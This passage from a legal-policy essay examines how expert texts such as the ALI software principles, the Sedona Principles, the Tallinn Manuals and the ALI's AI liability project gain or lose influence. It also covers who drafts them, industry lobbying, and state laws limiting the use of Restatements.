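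UCITA bound judges only in the two states that enacted it. Principles could not fail for lack of enactment, because they do not need a legislature's approval, but they also could not bind judges.

The text ran to more than 300 pages and covered matters such as vendors' use of code that automatically disables software. Most of the controversy was about one warranty, which sellers could not exclude by contract. Anyone who received payment for software would promise that it contained "no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware", as quoted in CIO's *New software contract principles prompt worries*.

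Suppose a company sells payroll software knowing that the software omits overtime whenever a shift runs past midnight. It tells nobody, and a customer underpays 200 workers. The company would have to pay for the customer's losses under the warranty. It would owe nothing under this warranty if it had disclosed the bug or not known about it.

Kaner called this a traditional commercial rule applied to software. Industry groups feared that it would expose them to crushing claims, because all software has bugs. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, usually on opposite sides, wrote to the ALI together on 14 May 2009 to ask for a delay. The Register's *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers* (2009) described the proposal as a warranty of "no material defects", which would have been a far harsher rule because it left out the requirement that the seller knew about the defect.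 On the actual wording, the industry's fear was exaggerated but not baseless, because a large vendor may know of thousands of bugs and would have to guess which ones a court would consider material.

The Linux Foundation (2009) also objected that the principles would interfere with open-source licences. This was a weaker complaint, because the warranty did not cover a programmer who gave code away. Its complaint about the process was better, because outsiders had to pay to read the draft and there was no public review before publication.

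ALI members approved the principles on 19 May, five days after the letter. The vote was unanimous, according to *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009), in which the reporters, Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke, reply to their critics. Kaner dismissed the letter in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts approved*. He thought its complaint that the ALI treated all software as packaged goods was a fair criticism of early drafts of UCITA, which Microsoft itself had helped to write, but not of the principles.

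After the vote, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Gutierrez (2009), wrote in *Different Business Models, Common Concerns* that the company would keep working to ensure that any application of the principles did not harm developers or consumers.

The warranty does not seem to have caught on, and no state's highest court is known to have adopted it. Two critics published a count of citations to the ALI's principles on family dissolution, but nobody appears to have done the same for these principles, so it is hard to say exactly how little courts have used them.

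Several explanations are plausible, though nobody has tested them. A customer has to prove what the vendor knew, which usually means getting its internal records, but many successful legal rules require similar proof. Many software contracts limit damages or send disputes to private arbitrators, whose decisions rarely become precedents. A judge who does get such a case can usually decide it under the sales statute or the law of fraud.

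### Judges with too many emails

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The federal discovery rules were written mostly for paper documents, but by 2000 an ordinary employment claim could involve huge numbers of emails, some stored only on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. Trial judges had to decide who should search the tapes and who should pay, often with little guidance from higher courts, because parties can seldom appeal a discovery order before the case ends.

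The Sedona Conference, a research institute in Arizona, brought lawyers and other specialists together to work on the problem. They issued a public draft of 14 principles in March 2003 and a first edition in January 2004. They presented the principles as best practices and recommendations, so they did not have to show that each one was already law.

Judge Shira Scheindlin cited the draft in October 2003 in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a sex discrimination case that became a leading authority on preserving emails. Other judges later cited it too, but they did not always follow it.

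In *Williams v. Sprint* (2005), former employees who claimed age discrimination asked for spreadsheets about a round of job cuts. Sprint handed them over after locking cells and removing the metadata, which records details such as who changed a file and when. The Sedona Principles then contained a presumption against having to produce metadata. The judge discussed the presumption at length but ordered Sprint to supply the metadata, because Sprint had removed it without asking and the spreadsheets were hard to understand without it. The second edition of the Principles, in 2007, replaced the presumption with guidance that parties should consider whether metadata would be useful.

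The ALI abandoned its 2004 wording after three years, and it seldom revises a section that quickly. A court that had adopted the wording as law would have been left with the abandoned rule. Because judges used the text as advice, they could ignore the part that worked badly, and the drafters could correct it.

The Supreme Court's amendments to the federal rules took effect in December 2006. Under one of them, a party need not at first produce electronic information that is "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". The Sedona drafters had similarly recommended that parties look to active files first and turn to backup tapes only when the need justified the expense. The resemblance does not prove that the rule-makers borrowed from Sedona. Both groups were studying the same problem at the same time, using many of the same cases, and the Sedona drafters revised their second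 edition partly to fit the new rules.

*Hyles v. New York City* (2016) is better evidence that the text can affect a decision, because the judge cited it against his own preference. An employee wanted the city to find relevant emails with machine learning software instead of keyword searches. Judge Andrew Peck, a well-known supporter of such software, agreed that it would probably work better. But he refused to order the city to use it, citing the sixth Sedona principle, which says that the party producing documents is best placed to choose its own methods.

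Influence on discovery orders is a modest success, because these orders usually bind only the parties and another judge can rule differently. Sedona's drafters got their text into wide use without having to persuade a state supreme court to change the law.

### Rules that governments can leave unanswered

A NATO-affiliated research centre in the Estonian capital invited international lawyers to set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, such as one state shutting down another's power grid. The result was the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, followed by a much longer second edition in 2017. The treaties on war and the customary rules between states were mostly much older than the internet. The manual was meant for governments' legal advisers, and some governments supported the work. The Dutch foreign ministry, for example, helped organise the European launch of the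 second edition, according to Defense Daily.

International law has no legislature and few courts that can compel states to appear. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A domestic court can make an expert's rule binding in one judgment, but the Tallinn experts needed many governments to accept their rules, including some that carry out cyber operations.

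In 2018 Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany compared the manuals' rules with what states had done in eleven cyber operations, all later than the first manual. They found that some states were much more interested in legal certainty than others. They concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, but thought states might become more willing to accept them as the need for a joint response to attacks grew.

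This is a sensible test, but a government's silence is hard to interpret. A government that suffers a cyberattack can expel diplomats, impose sanctions or retaliate in secret without naming the rule the attacker broke. It may accept the rule and still prefer to keep its evidence secret or its options open. Boer (2019), in *Lex Lata comes with a Date*, questions whether acceptance by states is the right test at all. Mačák, in *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand*, replies to Efrony and Shany that texts from outside government have a critical role in developing cyber law, partly because states face a strategic dilemma in this field.

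Since then many governments have published their views, which are easier to compare with the manuals than their behaviour is. Some agree with the manuals and others do not. Under the manual, violating another state's sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Britain's attorney general rejected that rule for cyber operations in 2018, accepting only the narrower ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Germany declared in 2021 that it essentially agreed with the manual that operations causing physical harm in another country violate that country's sovereignty. In 2019 the French defence ministry expressly disagreed with the manual over what counts as an attack in wartime, arguing that disabling a system can be enough, even without injury or physical damage.

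France's lawyers disagreed with the manual but still used it as the position they had to answer, and other governments' lawyers could then compare the two. The manuals have probably had more influence on which questions governments discuss than on the answers.

### Conditions for uptake

| Text | Existing law | Who wanted an answer | First users | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptoasset statement, 2019 | Plenty on property, little on cryptoassets | Investors, regulators, theft victims | An insurer and a High Court judge | General acceptance in court, then a supporting Act |
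| Software principles, 2009 | Sales statutes and many cases | Mainly reformers and customers | No prominent user | No known adoption of the warranty by a state high court |
| Sedona Principles, 2003 | Rules that assumed paper | Litigants and trial judges | Federal trial judges | Wide use, with some disagreement |
| Tallinn Manuals, 2013 and 2017 | Treaties and custom older than the internet | Government and military lawyers | Government legal advisers | Partial acceptance and open disagreement |

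The most convincing difference is whether somebody had to decide the question. Bryan could not grant the insurer's injunction without deciding whether bitcoins were property, and a judge hearing a dispute about backup tapes has to rule on it. In either case, a judge with little time could use a ready-made answer. But governments can respond to a cyberattack without taking a legal position, and software companies and their customers can settle or follow a contract that keeps the dispute out of court.

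Opposition seems to do the most damage to an expert statement when the opponents control how disputes arise. Microsoft lost the ALI's vote, but it and other vendors continued to write their own contracts. Investors, exchanges and theft victims mostly wanted courts to treat cryptoassets as property, and the people with most reason to object in *AA* were anonymous hackers. Cryptopia's creditors later argued the other side in New Zealand and lost, which shows that the argument could survive a real opponent, but a High Court judge in England had already approved the statement by then.

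Judges can also accept an expert answer more easily if it commits them to little else. The taskforce's main conclusion in 2019 was close to a yes or no. The taskforce reached it by applying a test that English lawyers already knew, and left remedies for later. Its 2026 statement on AI covers many separate questions, so a judge may well accept one part without considering the others.

The amount of existing law is a poor guide to how an expert statement will fare. There were very few decisions on cryptoassets and many on software contracts, yet the cryptoasset statement did better. The Tallinn experts also had little direct practice to work from, and their work had a mixed reception. A shortage of decisions may help a statement when a familiar general test fills the gap, but hurt it when the drafters have to choose between several plausible rules.

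Four histories cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the conditions tend to occur together. When a theft victim needs an urgent order, for instance, the judge must decide and the opponent is absent. A pattern can also easily appear by luck. Suppose a researcher compares the four texts on ten irrelevant yes-or-no features, with a separate coin toss deciding whether each text has each feature. Any single feature has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in the cryptoasset statement and the Sedona Principles and absent from the other two. The chance that at least one of the ten fits this pattern is about 48 per cent.

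All four texts are also well known, and lawyers rarely write about expert statements that were ignored, so a fair sample would probably contain many more failures. The measures of success differ too. A Sedona principle succeeds if one trial judge applies it in a discovery dispute, while a Tallinn rule needs the agreement of many governments.

Even in the clearest success, the taskforce's statement may have influenced courts less than the sequence of events suggests. Before the taskforce published anything, judges in England, Canada and Singapore were already treating cryptocurrency as property, though without much argument. If the taskforce had never met, English courts would probably have reached the same answer, perhaps a year or two later and with more disagreement about the reasons.

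## Who writes the texts

The ALI's AI project grew out of a conference in Palo Alto, held soon after ChatGPT appeared. Two research organisations, Carnegie and RAND, hosted it because they thought AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough. They invited people from the industry. They also invited a few tort scholars, including Mark Geistfeld, to tell the companies that tort law already applied to them. Liability was the subject of only one panel among many, but Geistfeld told Ballard Spahr that people in the industry came to want to know more precisely what the law required. He then developed a proposal for the ALI with Carnegie and "some people in the industry".

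People from businesses that may have to pay under the rules helped write the proposal for them. They may not have wanted lenient rules, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than an unknown one. The draft opens by confirming that AI companies are subject to ordinary tort law. Still, anyone who helps write a proposal can influence which questions the project takes up first and which it leaves out. Geistfeld did not name the people from industry or describe what they contributed.

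### Forty-nine advisers

Geistfeld said there were about 60 advisers, but the ALI's project page lists 49. The table sorts them by listed employer.

| Employer | Advisers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | Harvard, Stanford, Oxford, Vienna |
| AI and other technology companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Apple |
| Courts (including retired judges) | 8 | Three federal appeals courts, Colorado's supreme court |
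| Law firms that mostly act for businesses | 5 | Sidley Austin, Cooley |
| Other companies | 4 | Mondelez, KPMG |
| Law firms that often act for claimants | 3 | Fishman Haygood, Susman Godfrey |
| Civil society and research groups | 3 | RAND, EqualAI |

Six of the nine technology advisers work for developers of large AI models, two each at Anthropic and Google and one each at OpenAI and xAI. Together, these four developers have twice as many advisers as the claimants' law firms.

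Of the 49 advisers, 18 come from companies and the firms that usually defend them. The 25 judges and academics could outvote those 18 only if they mostly agreed with each other. Suppose the advisers took a straw vote on a rule that businesses wanted. If all 18 business advisers voted for it, the judges and academics split 13 to 12 against it, and the six advisers who are claimants' lawyers or from civil society groups voted against it, the rule would win by 30 to 19.

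A real vote would be messier, because businesses disagree about who should pay. Mondelez, a biscuit maker, presumably uses AI built by other firms, so it might prefer a rule that puts more liability on developers. The reporters can also go against a straw vote. But they hear the developers' objections early and in detail, and hear from far fewer people who represent the injured.

The Members Consultative Group is larger and more varied, with about 270 people. They include lawyers from Amazon, Google and Johnson & Johnson, the AFL-CIO (the main American trade union federation), the American Civil Liberties Union and several firms that bring mass injury claims. Christopher Appel, who attacked the consumer contracts draft on behalf of business, has joined, and so has Cem Kaner, who defended the software principles. Any ALI member can join the group. The American Law Institute's *Rules of the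 Council* (2025) normally require a candidate for ALI membership to have a sponsor, two supporters and a record of high achievement in law or a related profession. A count of the group would show little about its influence, since members sign themselves up and some may never attend a meeting.

### The taskforce's barristers and judges

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce used a much smaller group for its AI statement. Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner, whom Whittaker describes as leading technology barristers, wrote the text. They consulted eight experts, including three professors, two senior barristers and Whittaker himself. The statement's publication page lists all 14 without employers or clients, so readers cannot sort them by affiliation as easily as the ALI's advisers.

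English barristers generally have to accept work in their field from whichever side asks, which makes it harder to assign the drafters to a side. But they share habits and reputations. Lavy and David Quest, one of the eight experts, both also helped to write the 2019 cryptoasset statement. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had to make its case through the public consultation.

The taskforce is described as "industry-led" but has much more official backing than that suggests. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England, and 5RB names two other judges as members. A Ministry of Justice grant funds LawtechUK, the programme whose panel set up the taskforce. LawtechUK has also listed the UK head of fintech at the law firm Linklaters and a Law Commissioner as members, and an official from the financial regulator as an observer. Because of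 the Law Commissioner's role, the Law Commission's later support for treating cryptoassets as property did not confirm the 2019 statement wholly independently.

The taskforce's main bias may be towards finding English law ready for AI, rather than towards claimants or defendants. According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce exists to promote the use of English law for technology, so it would have found it awkward to publish the conclusion that English law wasn't ready. It concluded that the law is ready, which may well be correct. But the personal injury lawyers complained about this bias when they said the draft made unsettled questions look settled.

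Judges in both countries may later hear arguments based on texts they helped to prepare. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), which generally supports business, counted about 21 judges among the ALI's 65 officers, Council members and committee members, and suggested that a judicial ethics committee should reconsider judges' membership. Under the ALI's current rules, only the chief judge of each state's highest court joins automatically, and only while in office, so the foundation exaggerated when it wrote that every state supreme court judge is a member for life. Excluding judges would deprive drafters of their advice on which wording a court could use. A judge who advised on a particular section could instead leave cases about it to colleagues.

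### Predicting what a private legislature will write

Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The political economy of private legislatures*, asked what sort of rules a body like the ALI would tend to produce, whoever its members were. They treated it as a small parliament and worked out which texts could pass, based on the ALI's procedure and on assumptions about what each kind of participant wants. The procedure includes an annual meeting that gives no subject more than a day and a half.

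Their model predicts that such a body will reject major reforms and write many vague rules that leave the decision to judges. It will write precise rules mainly when one organised interest dominates, and those rules will usually favour that interest. Schwartz, in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, added that lobbying by rival interests produces either vague standards or no text.

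If AI developers were the only organised group at the ALI, they might ask for a rule that a developer has taken reasonable care if its model passes certain safety tests. Most members would know little about the tests and might see no reason to object. If claimants' lawyers were also organised, they might ask for a rule that failing any of the tests proves negligence. Neither group could then get its rule approved, so members might adopt a duty of "reasonable care" and leave judges and juries to decide how much the tests matter.

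Schwartz and Scott admitted that their evidence was mostly "anecdote and impression" and came from business law. Schwartz later argued that no critic had offered a theory that predicted better. He cited the 1998 Restatement on products liability, which he thought used standards so empty that they kept the law as it was. But courts in Connecticut and Wisconsin refused to adopt its design test because they thought it changed the law. Section 402A fits the prediction about reform even less well, because ALI members approved strict liability in 1964, when hardly any state had it.

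The model also makes it difficult to infer from a text who influenced it. *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, a comment on Scott's later work, discusses his explanation for the many open-ended rules in the original American statute on sales. Scott attributed them to reformers who dominated the drafting, an explanation that doesn't require rival lobbies. The AI draft's duty of reasonable care could therefore reflect either dominant reformers or rival lobbies. A simpler explanation is that negligence law has used the phrase for more than a century. A narrow, precise exemption for one industry would be better evidence of lobbying.

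### "Good tobacco"

Section 402A contains such an exemption. According to comment i, the source of the consumer test, "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful, but tobacco mixed with something like marijuana might be.

In *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts* (2012), Laposata, Barnes and Glantz traced how this example entered the Restatement, using internal documents that lawsuits had forced the tobacco companies to release. The archive of these documents held over 75 million pages by 2014. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, set out the study's chronology in a brief to the Connecticut Supreme Court.

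Drafts from 1958 and 1960 seemed to cover tobacco, at least by implication. At the ALI's meeting in May 1961, a member said the section would cover tobacco, and nobody disagreed. Tobacco lawyers soon began writing to each other about the danger to their cancer cases. In September a committee of lawyers from the big tobacco companies and their law firms decided the draft was unacceptable. Some of them met William Prosser, the reporter, in the week of 7 December. The next draft went to the ALI's Council on 1 March 1962 and was the first to include the "good tobacco" example. Members approved it that year and again in 1964 without discussing where it came from.

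This is strong evidence that the industry had private access to the reporter. The evidence that the meeting changed his mind is weaker. Keith Hylton, a torts scholar who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2013, called that evidence "largely circumstantial". He thought that Prosser cared too much about accuracy to give in to lobbyists, and that smokers in the mid-1960s knew the risks, so tobacco could pass the consumer test on its merits.

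Hylton's appeal to Prosser's accuracy is not very persuasive, since only three of the 40 cases on Prosser's list clearly supported strict liability. His other argument is better, although the tobacco example appeared two years before the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. The study's own chronology also helps Prosser. At the May 1961 meeting, before the tobacco lawyers got involved, he suggested that the text should make clear that "something must be wrong with the product itself". He seems to have held the general principle already, and the lawyers most plausibly persuaded him to name tobacco as an example. That still helped them a great deal, because a judge could read the example as settling the matter.

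The archive exists because people sued the tobacco companies, and there is nothing comparable for carmakers, drug companies or claimants' lawyers, who may have lobbied Prosser just as hard. The files also contain mostly the lobbyists' own accounts, and lobbyists have a reason to tell their clients that a meeting went well.

In 1969 a court relied partly on section 402A when it rejected a strict liability claim over a smoker's death. But Courthouse News reported in 2016 that Connecticut's supreme court had ruled that the section's "good tobacco" comment did not bar a smoker's claim against R.J. Reynolds.

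Laposata and colleagues also criticised the 1998 Restatement, whose reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, had both been paid consultants for tobacco companies. Blackstone Today's *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute* (2012) notes, however, that Twerski declined such work once the project began. The researchers thought the new text made tobacco claims nearly impossible to prove. Blackstone Today's writer, an ALI member who had represented claimants for thirty years, shared much of their anger but disagreed about the result. In *Tobacco Research Center replies to ALI on industry influence* (2013), he pointed out that lawyers had used the alternative-design test successfully against Philip Morris by showing how the company manipulated nicotine levels.

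The study concludes that courts should not treat ALI texts as neutral until the ALI has stricter rules on conflicts of interest. That goes too far. One suspicious example in a comment is a good reason to check other comments that favour a particular industry, but little reason to doubt a section on measuring damages for a blocked drain.

### Clients at the door

Council Rule 4.03 directs ALI members to "leave client interests at the door". They must speak and vote according to their own convictions. The ALI can expel a member who represents a client in its proceedings, but it keeps discussions about expulsion confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it enforces the rule.

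The rules for reporters are more detailed. The American Law Institute's *Policy Statement and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest* (2020) requires a prospective reporter to give the director a memorandum about outside work that could conflict with the project. A reporter who is later offered such work must discuss it with the director before accepting it, and should turn it down if the conflict is serious and has no good solution. A co-reporter can take over a particular issue. The ALI does not ban outside work altogether, because it pays reporters too little to ask them to give it up for years. Anyone can request a reporter's written disclosures, though the ALI may black out parts of them.

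Advisers and members of the consultative group have much lighter duties. They are supposed to be objective. If they know that a decision could materially benefit a client, they must disclose this but need not name the client. Laposata and colleagues criticised this rule in 2012, and the ALI kept it when it amended the policy in 2020.

Suppose a partner at a law firm advises the ALI on AI and also defends a chatbot company. When the advisers discuss a rule that would help the company, the partner can say that a client would benefit and keep arguing for the rule. The other advisers then know to be careful, but they don't know which company is involved or how much money is at stake. A judge who later reads the published text would see only the partner's name and firm. An OpenAI lawyer's interest is much easier to see because the list of advisers names OpenAI.

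The researchers preferred the approach of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. An expert with a conflict of interest can sit on one of their committees only if the conflict is unavoidable and disclosed to the public, and the committee as a whole must be balanced. The ALI could adopt public disclosure fairly easily, although some lawyers could not disclose everything because they owe their clients confidentiality. The ban would be harder to adopt because it would exclude the lawyers who know most about how AI claims work in practice, namely those who represent developers and those who sue them.

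The ALI's leaders mainly rely on its mixed membership. Blackstone Today's *ALI responds to criticism by Center for Tobacco Control* (2013) quotes the reply to the study from the ALI's president and director, who called independence a "point of honor" but thought it equally important that the ALI hear every significant point of view. Stephanie Middleton, the ALI's deputy director, argues in The ALI Adviser's *Leaving clients at the door* that members leave their clients behind but keep the views they formed while representing them. Geistfeld supports balance for a practical reason, which is that a one-sided text would have less effect. He considers the AI group highly representative, though not perfectly so.

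Middleton is honest to draw this distinction, but concedes a lot by doing so. A lawyer who has defended software companies for twenty years may sincerely believe that strict liability is a mistake, and would argue against it without thinking of any client. Blackstone Today adds that lawyers choose their clients as much as clients choose them. If so, the rule about clients does little to remove bias, and the ALI depends on opponents being present and paying attention.

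A mixed membership is better at catching a bias that people are already arguing about than one hidden in an example that looks harmless. In the 1960s, ALI members approved the "good tobacco" example without asking about it. By the time members were reviewing the 1998 Restatement, the issue was well known, and they voted to remove tobacco from a comment listing common but dangerous products whose makers would not be strictly liable for their design.

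### The opposite complaint

The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) thinks the ALI has become an advocacy group for wider liability. Its examples include the Restatement of Consumer Contracts and the concluding part of the third Restatement of Torts. ATRA's paper *From Legal Scholarship to Legal Advocacy* relies on Justice Scalia's complaint that the drafters had stopped describing the law. ATRA campaigns to limit civil lawsuits and has filed briefs supporting Chevron, Suncor, Daimler Trucks and CSX, so it has as clear an interest as the claimants' lawyers who quoted the tobacco study.

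ATRA's complaint about the third Restatement of Torts matters for AI because Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan derive their principles from that text. If the Restatement overstated liability in some area, the AI principles could repeat the error without any new lobbying. But ATRA's examples cannot establish a general lean, because it picked texts that its supporters dislike. One of them, on consumer contracts, also drew opposition from 23 state attorneys general who thought it was too favorable to business.

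Both complaints could be true, but of different projects. A fair test would compare a random sample of ALI sections with the case law at the time and record which side gained whenever a section departed from it. Nobody appears to have done this for the torts Restatements. The study would be expensive, and the consumer contracts dispute shows that researchers would disagree about how to code the cases, but it would provide much better evidence than the examples each side has chosen.

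### What a list of names can prove

The AI project's advisers include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, who can read the drafts and object to them before the public sees them, but few claimants' lawyers. This matters to whether the process is fair, even if the final text is excellent. The American Law Institute's founders wanted members who represented the profession as a whole, but a group can represent lawyers well and still include hardly anyone who speaks for injured people.

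A list of advisers cannot show who changed the text. The name of Victor Schwartz, a defence lawyer who advised the ALI on products liability, comes up 350 times in a search of the tobacco archive. That is good evidence of his ties to the industry, but it does not show that he got a particular sentence into the Restatement. The December 1961 meeting with Prosser would not have appeared on a list of advisers.

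Employers may also be a poorer guide to a draft than its reporters' earlier publications. Henderson and Twerski had made clear before the ALI chose them that they thought products liability had gone too far. Geistfeld was writing about liability for self-driving cars years before the Palo Alto conference, and had already concluded that existing doctrine could handle them. He and Ramakrishnan have since argued in their own names against making developers strictly liable for everything. If the AI principles reject general strict liability, the developers will probably be pleased, but the reporters might well have taken that position without the developers' involvement.

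Successive drafts and the comments on them would be much better evidence, because a researcher could check whether a sentence changed after a developer's lawyer objected and whether the reporters gave a reason. Only participants can do that for the AI project now. Once the text is public, readers could start by asking the reporters about the origin of any precise exemption that helps one kind of company and has no older case or explanation to support it.

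## How legislatures block, replace or copy expert statements

An industry that loses an argument inside the ALI can take it to a state legislature. Legislatures have responded to ALI texts by enacting different rules, restricting how courts may use the texts, or copying the texts' rules into statutes.

According to Feinman (2021), in *A User's Guide to the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance*, a statute normally governs the matters it covers, and judge-made law, including any Restatement that courts follow, governs the rest. For example, states have passed statutes on punitive damages and on hosts who serve alcohol, but most other tort law still comes from judges.

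### A different rule for trespassers

Under the traditional American rule, a landowner owed most adult trespassers little more than a duty not to injure them deliberately or recklessly. The third Restatement of Torts extended the duty of reasonable care to everyone on the land except "flagrant" trespassers, such as burglars. Under that rule, a man who took a short cut across a factory yard at night and fell into a pit could argue that the owner should have covered it.

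According to the American Tort Reform Association's *New ATRA Report*, 25 states passed laws rejecting this standard. That figure is best treated as approximate, because the association campaigns against wider liability and does not name the states. Texas passed such a law in 2011. Under it, a landowner generally owes a trespasser no duty of care except to avoid causing injury deliberately or through gross negligence.

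A statute like this is the most effective way for a legislature to reject a Restatement rule, because even a Texas judge who is completely convinced by the ALI's reasoning must apply the statute. Texas courts can still use the Restatement's sections on other subjects.

### The insurers' campaign

The Restatement of Liability Insurance covers policies that pay when somebody sues the policyholder. The ALI started it in 2010 as a Principles project and relabelled it a Restatement in 2014, according to *New ALI Restatement on Liability Insurance Draws Criticism* (Behrens and Appel, 2019). Behrens and Appel, two lawyers who act for businesses and insurers, object that the Restatement contains new rules that increase insurers' costs. The industry's opposition was the main reason the members' approval was delayed from 2017 to 2018, and six state governors wrote to the ALI to complain.

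On some questions it was hard to say what the settled law was, though the critics' main charge was that the text departed from it. For example, a person injured by a driver with $100,000 of cover might offer to settle for $90,000 when a jury might award $500,000. By going to trial, the insurer risks only $10,000 more than the settlement, while the driver risks $400,000. In a survey of 30 states that Feinman discusses, 13 require the insurer to give the driver's interests the same weight as its own when deciding whether to settle. Eight require it to decide as if the policy had no limit, and at least nine combine the two tests. The second test has a 17 to 13 majority if the combined states count towards it, but otherwise the first is more common.

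The critics had a stronger case on defence costs. An insurer sometimes defends a customer in court and later learns that the policy never covered the claim. *The Restatement of Liability Insurance in the Courts* (American Law Institute, 2021) acknowledges that a slight majority of courts at the time let insurers recover their defence costs, while the Restatement's rule did not.

Five states passed laws within about a year of the members' vote, and two more passed broader ones later. *What is Persuasive Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (Boyce and Dubose, 2020) sets out the wording of the first five laws.

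| State and year | Texts covered | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Liability Insurance Restatement | Not state policy and "not an appropriate subject of notice" |
| Michigan, 2018 | Liability Insurance Restatement | Courts "shall not apply a principle" from it unless state law already clearly contains that principle |
| North Dakota, 2019 | Liability Insurance Restatement | Nobody may treat it as "an authoritative reference" on the state's insurance law |
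| Arkansas, 2019 | Liability Insurance Restatement | Not state policy where it conflicts with Arkansas law or goes beyond it |
| Texas, 2019 | All Restatements | "Not controlling" |
| Kentucky, 2020 | Any explanatory legal text | Not law or state policy, and not "controlling authority" |
| Missouri, 2022 | Any secondary source | Not law or state policy where adopting it would change a right or remedy, or where it conflicts with Missouri law or goes beyond it |

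Tennessee instead enacted its own rule for interpreting insurance policies. Indiana and Louisiana only passed resolutions, which discourage courts from following the text but do not change the law.

The tort reform association announced the Missouri provision in May 2022 as part of Senate Bill 783, just after ALI members had approved the consumer contracts Restatement. The provision instead became law through Senate Bill 775, which the governor signed on 1 July 2022 (The Missouri Bar, *Governor completes actions on 2022 legislation, announces future extra session*, 2022). The Revisor of Missouri's *Laws in Force and Construction of Statutes* still listed the provision in 2026.

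### Whether a judge may still be persuaded

Texas courts have clearly continued to cite Restatements since the state passed its law. Later in 2019, a Texas appeal court cited a Restatement section and noted that it was "persuasive authority rather than controlling authority", as quoted by Boyce and Dubose. The state's supreme court cited the insurance Restatement with approval in 2021. The ALI calls the Texas law a truism because no Restatement controls a court anyway. The ALI is defending its own work, but the Texas courts' decisions are consistent with its view.

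Kentucky's law is harder to interpret. An earlier version of Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the interpretation of laws and declaring an emergency* (2020) still let courts use a legal text as an "informative or persuasive source", but the legislature dropped those words before it passed the final Act over the governor's veto. A critic of insurers could argue that the deletion was meant to stop courts from treating such texts as persuasive too. However, the final wording only forbids treating a text as controlling.

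A Kentucky appeal court used the insurance Restatement the following year to rule for an insurer, although the insurance industry had asked legislatures to reject the text. Kentucky State University had reported a claim 93 days after its policy ended, three days too late. The trial court thought the insurer still had to show that the delay had harmed it. Miller (2021) reports that the appeal court reversed that ruling, relying partly on section 35 of the Restatement. Kentucky's supreme court later affirmed the result.

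Michigan's restriction is much tighter. If a court can apply a principle only when Michigan law already clearly contains it, judges can't use the Restatement to fill gaps, which is what they most need it for. But a section could still influence a judge who finds it convincing and cites the older decisions listed in the reporter's notes instead.

Missouri's law matters most for AI because it covers every secondary source and expressly applies to points that state law does not address. A Missouri judge who held that an AI model is a product could not give the ALI's text as the reason. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Secondary sources do not constitute law or public policy, when*, limits what counts as Missouri law but does not forbid courts from developing the common law, so the judge could probably reach the same answer by independent reasoning. Balganesh wants courts to reason independently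 in much the same way without a statute.

The wording of each law also determines which AI texts it covers. Texas's law refers only to Restatements, so it doesn't cover the ALI's AI project, which is a set of Principles. Kentucky's and Missouri's laws are broad enough to cover Principles and also the UK taskforce's Legal Statement, if a lawyer ever cited it there.

These laws may still have some effect on cautious judges, and on lawyers who would rather not cite a source the legislature has criticised. But courts could already reject the insurance Restatement. Nevada's supreme court refused to follow it on recovering defence costs because Nevada applies ordinary contract rules to insurance. For the same reason, the court agreed with it on damages. By December 2021, more than 50 decisions had cited the Restatement, some for insurers and some against them.

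### Rules that legislatures copied

Richard Revesz, then director of the American Law Institute, collected examples of legislatures adopting rules from Restatements in a 2019 letter to the institute's members. The most complete success concerned trustees, who invest money for other people. A Restatement published in 1992 set out the "prudent investor" rule, which judges a trustee's investments as a whole portfolio. By 2006 every state had enacted law in line with the rule, some through a model Act that drew on the Restatement. Financial theory had been moving in the same direction for decades, so the Restatement was not the only cause, but it gave legislators tested wording.

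In Indiana, a definition from the second Restatement of Torts became binding in stages. In 1993 a state commission had to decide whether a body of water was a "lake" under a conservation statute, and it borrowed the definition in section 842 of the Restatement. Two years later it put the substance of that definition into a regulation, and in 2008 the legislature enacted it.

Missouri has both copied and restricted the ALI's work, so a state can evidently object to the ALI's general authority while keeping the ALI rules it likes. Its legislature had enacted a version of section 402A, and its Attorney General's rules on unfair trading cite the second Restatement of Contracts on good faith and on unconscionable terms.

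Revesz chose successful examples, and most of them involve definitions or rules that few people opposed. One exception is the federal vaccine law of 1986. A House committee explained in its report that a section of the law set out the principle in comment k to section 402A. That comment protects sellers of useful products that cannot be made completely safe.

Copying made the principle binding, but it also put its meaning beyond the ALI's control, because courts interpret the words a legislature enacts and may reach results the original drafters did not intend. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a family could sue over a vaccine's design. The dissenting justices relied on comment k. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, thought the statute's wording was too different from the comment's to carry the same meaning, and held that the statute barred all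 design claims against vaccine makers.

England's 2025 Act on digital assets was a more cautious endorsement, because it confirmed the taskforce's main answer on cryptoassets without copying the reasoning behind it.

### European product law and software

The European Union has legislated on several questions that the AI reporters are still debating. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. A directive works through national statutes, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rules.

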